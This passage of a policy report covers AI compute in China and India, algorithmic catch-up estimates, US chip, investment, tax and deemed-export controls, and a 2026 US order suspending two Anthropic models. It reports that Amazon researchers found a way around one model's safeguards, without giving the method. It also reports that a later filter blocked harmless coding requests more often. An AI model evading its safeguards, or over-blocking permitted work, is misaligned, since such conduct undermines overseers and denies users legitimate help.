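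Protection plausibly helped, but this is hard to prove. In Ma and Zhang's model, foreign competition held back invention by Chinese manufacturers only slightly, though manufacturing may be a poor guide to internet services. Protection can also make companies complacent, and many countries that restrict foreign internet services have no frontier AI developer.

Protection probably mattered most before large language models existed, because it helped create companies that could later afford to build them. It is a weaker explanation for developers such as DeepSeek, whose open-weight models compete with American ones around the world.

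### Compute in China and India

China came close to the frontier despite having much less compute than the United States. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has roughly a quarter of the total, equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100s, the chip Epoch AI uses as a standard unit for comparing chips.

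American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China, so some buyers have smuggled them in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total compute. This implies that China has about 2 million in total, less than half of what Google has. The smuggling estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

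China also makes its own chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend series. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is less powerful. The programming tools for Chinese chips are also buggy and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which predicts that developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

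Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, gives an idea of the difference in scale. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images. AI chips produce a lot of heat, so the size and number of cooling units on a building show roughly how much power its computers can use. Cottier and Bye left out one part of the campus because it had too few cooling towers for powerful AI chips. Three of the four remaining buildings appeared to be running. In some images the cooling fans had left coloured traces, a sign that they were turning.

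They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate how many chips the site held. Assuming that chips went into use four months after sale, they arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. A 910C has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, so the whole site has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is around 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

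Horinger's share changes quickly. It fell to about 5.5% by late November, when Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the American site at 1.475 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

India's public supply of chips is smaller still. Kumar, a columnist for the newspaper Rising Kashmir, writes that the IndiaAI Mission has deployed 38,000 chips and aims for 100,000 by the end of 2026. Start-ups can rent an H100 for 67 rupees an hour, well under a dollar, compared with $2 to $4 from Amazon's cloud service. The government pays about 40% of the cost for most users and all of it for companies building foundation models. The largest allocation, 4,096 chips, went to the Indian start-up Sarvam AI.

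| Owner, site or user | Compute | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google, worldwide | about 5 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| All of China, end of 2025 | about 2 million H100-equivalents | calculated from Epoch AI |
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1,475,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
| Horinger, November 2026 | 81,000 H100-equivalents | Cottier and Bye |
| IndiaAI Mission | 38,000 chips | Kumar |
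| Sarvam AI's share of the mission's chips | 4,096 chips | Kumar |

Horinger alone cost about $6.4 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, nearly five times the IndiaAI Mission's budget for five years.

### What Indian developers have built

India does have its own models. Sarvam AI launched two at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Ecosystem*. The government is also supporting BharatGen, a project to build an Indian large language model. Shortly before the summit, Rajagopalan called the country's foundation models "promising but narrow" in *India's AI Wedding Buffet*.

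*Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026 by the American research firm Rhodium Group, is more pessimistic. It reports that India's effort to build frontier models from scratch has run into serious obstacles, and that Chinese models now look attractive as a starting point. A developer that adapts an open-weight model saves most of the cost of training but has to wait for someone else to release the next model.

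The IndiaAI Mission may have spread its chips too thinly. Hari Balaji, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Business Standard (2026) that the government should concentrate subsidised chips on "a few deserving players". Even if all 38,000 chips were H100s, they would provide less than half of Horinger's compute, and no single developer has more than about a ninth of them. Many Indian companies also do not want to train a large model. The chief technology officer of Judge Group India, an IT company, said the company mainly uses chips to run and fine-tune existing models (fine-tuning means training a model a little further for a particular purpose).

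India's position is partly a choice. Kapoor and Saad describe an official survey that advised the country to develop several industry-specific models instead of a frontier model, citing rising cost and heavy use of resources. Abhishek Singh, the first chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, puts more weight on independence. He told ThePrint that sovereign AI, which a country controls itself, is as strategic as atomic energy or space technology. ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, describes a continuing disagreement over whether India should build its own foundation model or find practical uses for existing ones.

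Both sides have a reasonable case. Specialised models could help Indian farmers and hospitals much sooner, at a cost the government can afford. But a country that relies on foreign models could lose access to them in a dispute, and would then have little time to train a replacement. India's budget suggests that it has mostly chosen the cheaper option, even though its officials talk about independence.

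### Why hosting data centres is not enough

Much more money is going into data centres in India than into Indian models. Rhodium Group counts over $300 billion in investment commitments in the year to October 2026. It expects India's operating capacity to at least triple within three years, and more optimistic forecasts predict a sixfold increase. The government offers a 20-year tax holiday, and states add concessions on land and power. Mumbai is the second-cheapest major data-centre hub to build in, after Shanghai.

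Commitments to build data centres in India do not guarantee that they will be finished, and a typical project can need 30 to 40 separate approvals. India has plenty of cheap solar power, but in the second quarter of 2026 it wasted 11% of its solar generation because the grid could not carry it. Data centres also need electricity at night, when solar panels produce none.

Who will use the computers matters more to India's AI developers. According to Rhodium Group, existing compute in India is "severely underutilized at home" despite the subsidised prices, and the new data centres will mainly serve foreign companies' global cloud businesses. Chinese developers that are short of compute may also rent some of it, as long as American export controls leave them a way to.

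A host country gets tax revenue, construction work and some permanent jobs, and may also get faster and more reliable AI services. It does not automatically get model weights, training methods or a say in what the computers do. Even owning the chips is different from having the models that run on them. SpaceX's AI business owns the chips in Colossus 2, for example, but Anthropic and two other companies also use them.

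India's unused chips also suggest that its developers lack more than compute. If Indian start-ups had the money and experienced staff to train large models, they would presumably rent more of this subsidised capacity. Suitable compute may still be scarce, because the unused chips could be too few or too scattered for one very large training run.

The Gulf states plan to host AI computing on a larger scale. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi and imports of 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Cottier and Bye count each B200 or B300 chip as about 2.5 H100s. If the UAE imported only these chips, one year's imports would equal about 1.25 million H100s, roughly 15 times Horinger's capacity. Saudi Arabia's agreements included more than $80 billion in AI investments between Saudi and American companies.

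These were plans, so they do not show how many chips arrived. Both countries have plenty of money, but neither is home to a developer that rivals the best in China. Egan recommends that the United States keep the most advanced training at home and in the countries of its closest allies, and provide partners with less powerful computing. The Gulf states would then have large data centres but still depend on American companies for the best models.

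Indian states may find it hard to maintain support for the data centre boom. Rhodium Group expects opposition to grow because states justified their incentives by promising jobs that data centres cannot deliver. Local residents may also object to sharing land, water and power with computers that mostly serve customers abroad.

### How quickly better methods make up for fewer chips

China's developers can come close to the frontier with less compute because training methods keep improving. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) measures this improvement by putting many models and tests on one scale. According to Epoch AI's summary of the same name, the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

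Suppose a developer has 7% of a rival's compute, C. After t years, better methods make each unit of compute worth 6^t units today. The developer reaches the rival's present level when:

0.07 × C × 6^t = C

t = ln(1/0.07) / ln(6) = 2.66 / 1.79 ≈ 1.5 years

By then the rival has also improved, so if both continue to improve at the same rate and neither adds compute, the smaller developer stays 1.5 years behind.

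The most important assumption is that both developers learn about new methods at the same time. If the smaller one always learns about them six months late, it needs two years instead of one and a half. American companies keep many of their methods secret, so some delay is likely, though published papers, departing employees and distillation shorten it.

The calculation also assumes that both developers put the same share of their compute into training one model, have equally good data, and benefit equally from each new method, though some methods may work better at large scale. The 7% figure compares data centres rather than developers. Several companies share Colossus 2, Horinger probably has many users, and a developer can use more than one site. Cottier and Bye's confidence interval for Horinger corresponds to about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2, or a delay of 1.9 to 1.2 years.

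Estimates of how fast methods improve vary even more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists several lower ones, including a threefold annual gain from Gundlach and colleagues and a guess of about fourfold from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a much higher range. It looks at the models from 2023 to 2025 that used compute most efficiently and includes improvements from the later stages of training.

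| Annual improvement in efficiency | Time for a developer with 7% of the compute to reach its rival's present level |
|---|---|
| 3 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 29 months |
| 4 times (Amodei) | 23 months |
| 6 times (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 18 months |
| 16 times (MIRI, low estimate) | 12 months |
| 60 times (MIRI, high estimate) | 8 months |

Chinese developers seem to do better than the sixfold rate would predict. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts American compute at five times China's, but Chinese models only three to six months behind. At the sixfold rate, the formula gives a delay of 11 months for a fivefold disadvantage. A six-month delay would require methods to improve 25-fold a year, which is within MIRI's range.

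The difference has other possible explanations. The AI Futures Project points out that both countries divide their chips among many companies, so the best Chinese developer may have more than a fifth of the compute of its American rivals. Distillation also lets a follower reach an existing level of capability with less compute than the formula implies. Compute still matters in either case, because the leader has to spend it on experiments that fail as well as those that succeed, while a follower can copy what already works.

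China's disadvantage may also keep growing in absolute terms. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and that compute cost them around 60% more than it would have without sanctions. If American companies paid what Chinese companies would have paid without sanctions, Chinese companies got less than a sixth as much new compute as American ones that year.

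### Whether AI research makes location matter more

Companies opened offices in India largely because they could not hire enough programmers at home. AI agents can now do much of that programming without the need for visas, so companies that can add agents instead of engineers may have less reason to open another office abroad.

AI developers already use agents heavily. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's R&D led by Claude rose from less than 1% to 26%. At OpenAI, the average researcher's daily use of agents rose from the equivalent of half a working day to 5.7 working days. These figures don't measure how much AI speeds up research, but they suggest that compute is becoming a partial substitute for junior research staff.

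If so, countries with more compute could do more research with the same number of people. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees and argues that the number a country can employ depends on its compute. With about ten times China's compute, the United States could run about ten times as many. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has the equivalent of 1.8 million Nvidia B300 chips, more than 36 times what DeepSeek has. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) puts AI systems that improve AI systems at the centre of the American debate over chip controls.

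The leading developers also decide who may use their best models. Anthropic could give an engineer it employs in Bengaluru the same tools as a colleague in San Francisco, but an engineer at an Indian start-up can use only what Anthropic sells and may have to wait months for a comparable open-weight model.

Other evidence from 2026 favours offshore engineers. Rhodium Group argues that India's IT companies have a cost advantage in forward-deployed engineering, in which engineers work with a customer to fit AI into its business. This work requires detailed knowledge of old software and how an organisation runs, and demand for it may increase as models improve. Anthropic also expanded in India in 2026, even as its researchers relied more on AI.

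AI agents could replace engineers who write routine tests while making experienced engineers more valuable, because one person can now direct several agents. The effect on India therefore depends on which kind of engineer companies employ there. AI threatens routine programming more than work with customers, but neither involves designing frontier models. India could keep growing as a place to deploy AI while the research behind new models stays near the leading companies' headquarters.

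If automated research strongly favours the places with the most compute, American developers should now be pulling further ahead of Chinese ones. The gap in Artificial Analysis' scores did grow, by 6 points in little more than a month. But AISI found that open-weight models had not fallen further behind on cyberattacks by December. Neither result is conclusive, because a month is a short time and cyberattacks are only one kind of task.

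There is even less evidence about the effect on offshore offices. The latest detailed figures on American companies' R&D in India are for 2023, before AI agents could do much research. Researchers could compare hiring since then at offices that mostly did routine programming with hiring at offices that mostly worked with customers. If AI is replacing offshore engineers, hiring should have slowed first at the programming offices.

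Automated research could also weaken the assumption that new methods reach everyone, because a company's agents stay on its own servers, whereas engineers take know-how to new jobs. If agents let the leader improve its methods 12-fold a year while the developer with 7% of its compute improved sixfold, and neither learned from the other, the smaller developer would reach the leader's present level in 1.5 years. But four years from now, it would be about 2.2 years behind the leader.

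## How home governments control research done abroad

No American law requires a company to keep its research in the United States, and a company can hire a thousand engineers in Bengaluru without government approval. The government does control some of what headquarters may send those engineers, and its tax rules affect the cost of employing them. It also restricts American investment in Chinese technology companies. Different departments hold these powers, and most of the recent rules are meant to slow China down, not to manage research offshoring in general.

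### Chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports that have both civilian and military uses. A company may need a licence because of the item, its destination, its recipient or its intended use. The controls still apply after a product leaves the country, so a distributor in Singapore can need an American licence to resell a chip. They also apply to many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, including Nvidia's, which are made in Taiwan.

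The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. It rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy for chips with a TPP below 21,000, such as Nvidia's H200 (BIS, 2026). It had previously presumed it would refuse licences to sell these chips to China, but it now considers each application separately if the applicant meets certain conditions. Nvidia's faster B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is still above the limit.

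US controls on chip exports depend on who owns the buyer as well as on the destination. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips are going to another country. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by buying chips through a subsidiary in Malaysia. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, by the American law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes BIS's May 2026 guidance on this requirement.

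BIS also requires American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories develop or make advanced chips, even if no American product is involved. No equivalent rule covers an American who joins a Chinese AI developer, unless the work has a purpose such as military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

Smugglers evade the chip controls, but until November 2026, renting the chips was a legal way around them.

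### Renting compute in another country

In 2009, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. A Malaysian company could therefore buy advanced chips and rent them to a Chinese developer that could not have bought them itself. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that a new rule narrows this gap without closing it. BIS says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

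The US Bureau of Industry and Security's interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its chips to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The limit applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips have arrived.

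Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s, or less than 1% of Huawei's data centre in Horinger. That is still enough for a good deal of research. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.8 million hours of chip time on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. With 760 chips, the same run would take about five months:

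2,800,000 hours ÷ 760 chips ≈ 3,700 hours ≈ 153 days

A developer trying to match the best models of 2026 would need far more. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use and some model development, but makes it hard for a Chinese company to rent enough chips in one place for a frontier training run.

Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also restored licence requirements for advanced chips going to a list of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to that list. American-owned buyers in the five added countries are exempt, but exporters must report sales to them. India is not one of the five, and an Indian data centre can still buy chips to serve Indian or American customers, but its supplier needs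 a licence if the supplier knows that a Chinese developer will rent more than the limit.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the limit at each of several unconnected sites, or work through a customer whose real owner is hard to identify. The rule also depends on what the supplier knows. It covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not appear to stop a Chinese company from renting chips inside the United States.

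Two members of Congress proposed a partial answer to that problem in June 2026. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that their Cloud Security Act would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse. A company could therefore stay silent to keep a customer.

### Investment

Export controls do not stop an American fund from investing in a Chinese AI developer, which can use the money to pay its engineers. The Treasury Department has restricted some of these investments since 2 January 2025. Its rule applies to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, anyone in the United States, and companies organised under American law. American companies must also take reasonable steps to prevent foreign firms they control from making prohibited deals.

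The rule covers investments in Chinese companies that work on advanced semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. For AI, the limits depend mostly on the number of operations used to train a model. An American may not invest in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or 10^24 if the data is mainly biological sequences. Above 10^23, the investment is allowed, but the investor must notify the Treasury. If a model is intended for military use or mass surveillance, the investment can be banned regardless of the number of training operations.

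DeepSeek's V3 would not have crossed the main threshold. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each active parameter and each unit of text:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Under the compute thresholds alone, an American investor in DeepSeek at that time would have had to notify the Treasury but could have completed the deal. If methods improve sixfold each year, as Epoch AI estimates, a capability that takes 10^25 operations today will take about 1.7 × 10^24 in a year. The rules will therefore allow investment in increasingly capable models unless the Treasury lowers the thresholds.

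An American company that builds a new laboratory in China to do covered work also counts as an investor. But it may keep funding work that its Chinese affiliate was already doing when the rule took effect, and anyone may buy publicly traded shares. The rule does not apply to a laboratory in India or to an engineer who takes a job in Beijing. Start-ups can also leave China, as the AI agent company Manus did when it moved to Singapore, and this makes it harder to judge whether they count as Chinese.

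Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The law adds hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the technologies covered, and adds Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and the Maduro government of Venezuela to the targets. The Treasury has 450 days to write the regulations, so they are due in March 2027.

### Tax

Tax is the only one of these instruments that applies to ordinary research in a friendly country. Before 2022, an American company could deduct the full cost of research at home or abroad in the year it spent the money. Congress then made companies spread the deduction over five years for domestic research and 15 years for foreign research. In July 2025 it restored the immediate deduction for domestic research only.

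A deduction is worth less if a company has to wait for it. Suppose a company spends $100 on research, pays tax at 21% and discounts future money at 8% a year. If the work is in the United States, it saves $21 at once. If the work is abroad, it deducts $6.67 a year and saves $1.40 in tax each time:

present value = $1.40 × (1 − 1.08^−15) ÷ 0.08 = $1.40 × 8.56 ≈ $12

The foreign work therefore costs $88 after tax and the domestic work costs $79. (The actual rules start the 15 years halfway through the first tax year, which can raise the $12 by about 50 cents.) Going abroad adds about $9 to the after-tax cost, compared with about $5 under the rules for 2022 to 2024.

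The wage gap is much larger. According to the 2013 figures that Heston and Zwetsloot cite, research staff abroad cost little more than half as much as staff in the United States. The table shows what happens if work that costs $100 in the United States costs less in another country.

| Cost abroad before tax | Tax saving | Cost abroad after tax | Cost in the US after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $12 | $88 | $79 |
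| $90 | $11 | $79 | $79 |
| $75 | $9 | $66 | $79 |
| $50 | $6 | $44 | $79 |

The tax rule changes which location is cheaper only if foreign research costs between about 90% and 100% as much as American research. It might affect a choice between Seattle and Vancouver, but is unlikely to affect one between Seattle and Bengaluru. A foreign team that costs half as much would still be better value if it did only 60% as much work.

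The calculation leaves out the research tax credit, which the United States gives only for work done at home, and any incentives from the host country. It also assumes that the American parent pays for the research, as it usually does when it contracts the work to its own affiliate and keeps the results. For a start-up with little cash, waiting 15 years may hurt more than an 8% discount rate implies.

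In September 2025, Senator Bernie Moreno introduced a much harsher bill, the HIRE Act. It would tax payments for foreign work that benefits American consumers at 25% and stop companies from deducting those payments at all. If it applied to this research, work costing $50 abroad would cost $62.50, still less than the $79 it would cost at home.

### Technology, model weights and foreign staff

Software and designs can leave a country without passing through customs. The export rules therefore also cover technology, meaning the information needed to develop, make or use a controlled item. Emailing the design of a restricted chip to Shanghai is an export, and showing it to a Chinese engineer in California can be a deemed export.

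Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing technology or source code to a foreign person can be a deemed export, which counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The employer needs a licence if it would need one to send the same information there. An engineer on an H-1B visa is a foreign person, but citizens and permanent residents of the United States are not. An Indian engineer and a Chinese engineer on the same team may therefore be allowed to see different files. Employers must certify in the visa petition whether they need a licence, so they have to address this before the engineer arrives.

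The rule does not cover published research, the general skills that engineers learn at work, or object code (the compiled form of a program that a computer runs). BIS's control list also has no category for methods of training language models. A researcher who has learned how to run a large training job can usually take that knowledge to another country without a licence.

In January 2025, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created an export-control category for model weights and required licences to export those of the most powerful closed models, but not open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed most of it, including the category for weights, in November 2026. American developers therefore face no standing licence requirement specifically for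 weights when they put a model on servers in India. However, the government can impose a requirement on a single company in an afternoon, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had stronger safeguards against misuse, especially cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work.

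On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. The requirement applied in every country and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

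The letter was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. BIS can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence, and had already done so fairly regularly for chip exports to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal.

#### The legal basis

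Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence if an item might go to the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That regulation is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreigner, including people from allied countries.

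It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. A user types a request and gets an answer, but never sees the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology. BIS had also given companies opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown argues that the bill suggests some legislators thought BIS lacked that power.

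The government could reply that a model's answers reveal enough about it to make distillation possible. Harvard Law Review rejects this argument by comparing the answers to object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The comparison is reasonable, though distillation may be considerably easier than reconstructing a large program.

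In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government and called its legal authority plausible. Rozenshtein has suggested that a model's individual answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That argument might apply to detailed instructions for building such an item, but the order covered both models as a whole and did not identify any such answers.

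No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had used Fable 5 and sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing in part that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

#### The two accounts

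The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence. It later found that several less capable models could produce the same reported results. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It argued that recalling models over such narrow flaws would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

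Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own assessment of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. Ordinary licence applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but Kessler said this kind of letter did not need their approval.

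Anthropic's tests are good evidence that this report revealed little new. They don't rule out a more serious weakness, and Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find one. A government that feared such a weakness might reasonably have wanted to act before it had proof. That could justify a short suspension, but it doesn't explain why the order distinguished between users by nationality, since American criminals can misuse a model too.

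On 26 June, Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign employees, certain trusted partners and those partners' foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies could then use it, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back online the next day. By then, Anthropic had added a filter to block the reported technique, though this also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, and computing power to test them.

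Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS could limit a model's release if they did not cooperate with the voluntary testing programme the president set up on 2 June. If refusing to join can lead to an export order, the programme is less voluntary.

#### Consequences for laboratories with foreign staff

For two weeks, a government order barred Anthropic from letting its foreign researchers use its newest models, even at headquarters. The order depended on nationality as well as location, so moving an Indian engineer from Bengaluru to San Francisco would not have given them access. Permanent residence would have, but Indians can wait more than a decade for it because American law limits the number of green cards for each country.

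The legal case for the order was probably strongest for employees who worked directly with the weights. According to the Harvard Law Review, giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, unlike letting a customer ask questions. If a court had overturned the order for customers, the government might still have been able to apply it to foreign researchers inside the company. A developer with many foreign staff therefore cannot rely on the June order's weak legal basis to protect it from a future order.

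Companies that only used the models had a similar problem. An American bank, for example, might have an Indian capability centre whose software sends requests to Claude automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that such companies might also need to block indirect access by foreign employees, contractors and affiliates, and advised them to find every internal tool that could call the models.

A developer could prepare by recording the nationality of everyone with access to its weights and building a way to remove access one group at a time. This would have let Anthropic keep serving confirmed American users in June. But it would require the company to collect proof of citizenship from a very large number of customers, and to build teams in which some researchers could lose access to their own project overnight.

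### Foreign engineers on defence systems

A company can keep a system in the United States and still have people abroad maintain it. In July 2025, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain cloud systems for the US Defense Department. Because the department required people who handled its sensitive data to be American citizens or permanent residents, Microsoft hired "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered commands for the engineers in China.

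The arrangement depended on the escorts noticing harmful commands. ProPublica found that many escorts had much less technical skill than the engineers they supervised, and some earned little more than the minimum wage. An escort might have followed the access rule exactly and still have run code they did not understand. ProPublica reported a serious risk but no known theft of data.

Microsoft announced within days that engineers in China would no longer support the Defense Department's cloud systems. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a review. In December 2025, the defence act that expanded investment screening also barred people in China and other hostile countries from these systems.

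Export controls were poorly suited to this problem because the engineers could influence a system without receiving its data or source code. As a customer, the Defense Department could address the problem more directly by setting conditions on who worked on its contracts. But those conditions protect only the systems the government pays for, so they would not apply to servers where a private AI developer stores its weights unless the developer had agreed to similar terms.

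An AI developer could make the same mistake as Microsoft if it let an engineer abroad send commands to a training system through a less experienced colleague in the United States. It would be safer for someone who understands the code to check each change before it runs, and for the developer to limit what any single engineer can do. This would take more time from senior staff, who are expensive, and would reduce the savings from using foreign engineers.

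### Whether controls keep capability at home

The case for controls is strongest for chips, because few companies can make advanced ones and sanctions have made compute scarcer and more expensive in China. Chinese developers still stayed within months of the frontier for most of 2026. They would plausibly have been closer with unlimited chips, so a small gap does not prove that the controls failed. Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls.

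*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes two ways strict export controls could backfire. American companies lose sales that would have paid for their next products, and foreign customers have more reason to buy elsewhere or develop their own alternatives. The first problem is less serious when a chipmaker can sell everything it makes to other customers. The second takes longer to appear but may already be happening in China, where Huawei has a large market that Nvidia cannot fully serve.

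Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) go further and argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading. This is more convincing for models than for chips. Customers can often switch models by changing a few lines of code, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was one of the models that reproduced the results in Amazon's report. For the abilities described in that report, the June order denied foreigners an American product when they could have used a Chinese one. The order may have done more to limit access to Mythos 5's strongest abilities, but Anthropic was already restricting those to selected partners.

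In *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, published in the Indian media two days after the order, Kohli (2026) argued that India could no longer depend on foreign models. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, reported anger in Europe and gains for Chinese competitors. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis replied that it was wrong to see the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. Christakis is probably right about the motive, since the order also cut off Americans. But whatever the US government intended, a hospital in Mumbai that lost its software for 18 days would have the same reason to find a second supplier.

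Finding a second supplier is much easier than training a frontier model. India's AI budget is far too small for the country to replace American models with its own quickly, so Indian companies are more likely to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup. American developers would then lose some business, but India would not gain a frontier developer.

Researchers could estimate the lost business by comparing foreign companies that relied on Fable 5 in early June with similar ones that used other American models, to see which were more likely to add a Chinese or local model over the following year. They would need to separate the effect of the order from the effect of price. The order did not stop Anthropic from expanding abroad itself, and the company announced its Indian laboratory less than six months later.

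Visa limits are more likely than deemed-export rules to move research out of the United States, because a company can employ the same engineer in another country. Deemed-export rules give it much less reason to move the engineer, since it would usually need a licence to send the technology abroad as well. They give it a reason to hire an American instead, or to put foreign staff on projects that use no controlled technology. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) argues that the government needs a standard way to assess models and milder remedies than a complete shutdown. For a developer with foreign staff, a milder remedy might be to restrict a model's most dangerous functions for everyone while researchers of any nationality keep working on a fix.

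## How host governments hold on to research, and how companies leave

A home government can restrict what headquarters sends abroad. In June 2026, for example, the United States barred Anthropic from giving foreigners its newest models. A host government has power over the staff, offices and files already on its territory, and China uses that power far more than India does.

### What a host government can restrict

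China controls know-how mainly through a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence from the Ministry of Commerce. Exporting includes licensing a patent to a foreign buyer or moving technology abroad as part of an investment, so a company may need a licence to send a design to its own office in Singapore. In 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added content-recommendation algorithms to the catalogue. But the catalogue does not cover AI in general. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, notes that the controls on speech recognition and AI interfaces apply only to technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages.

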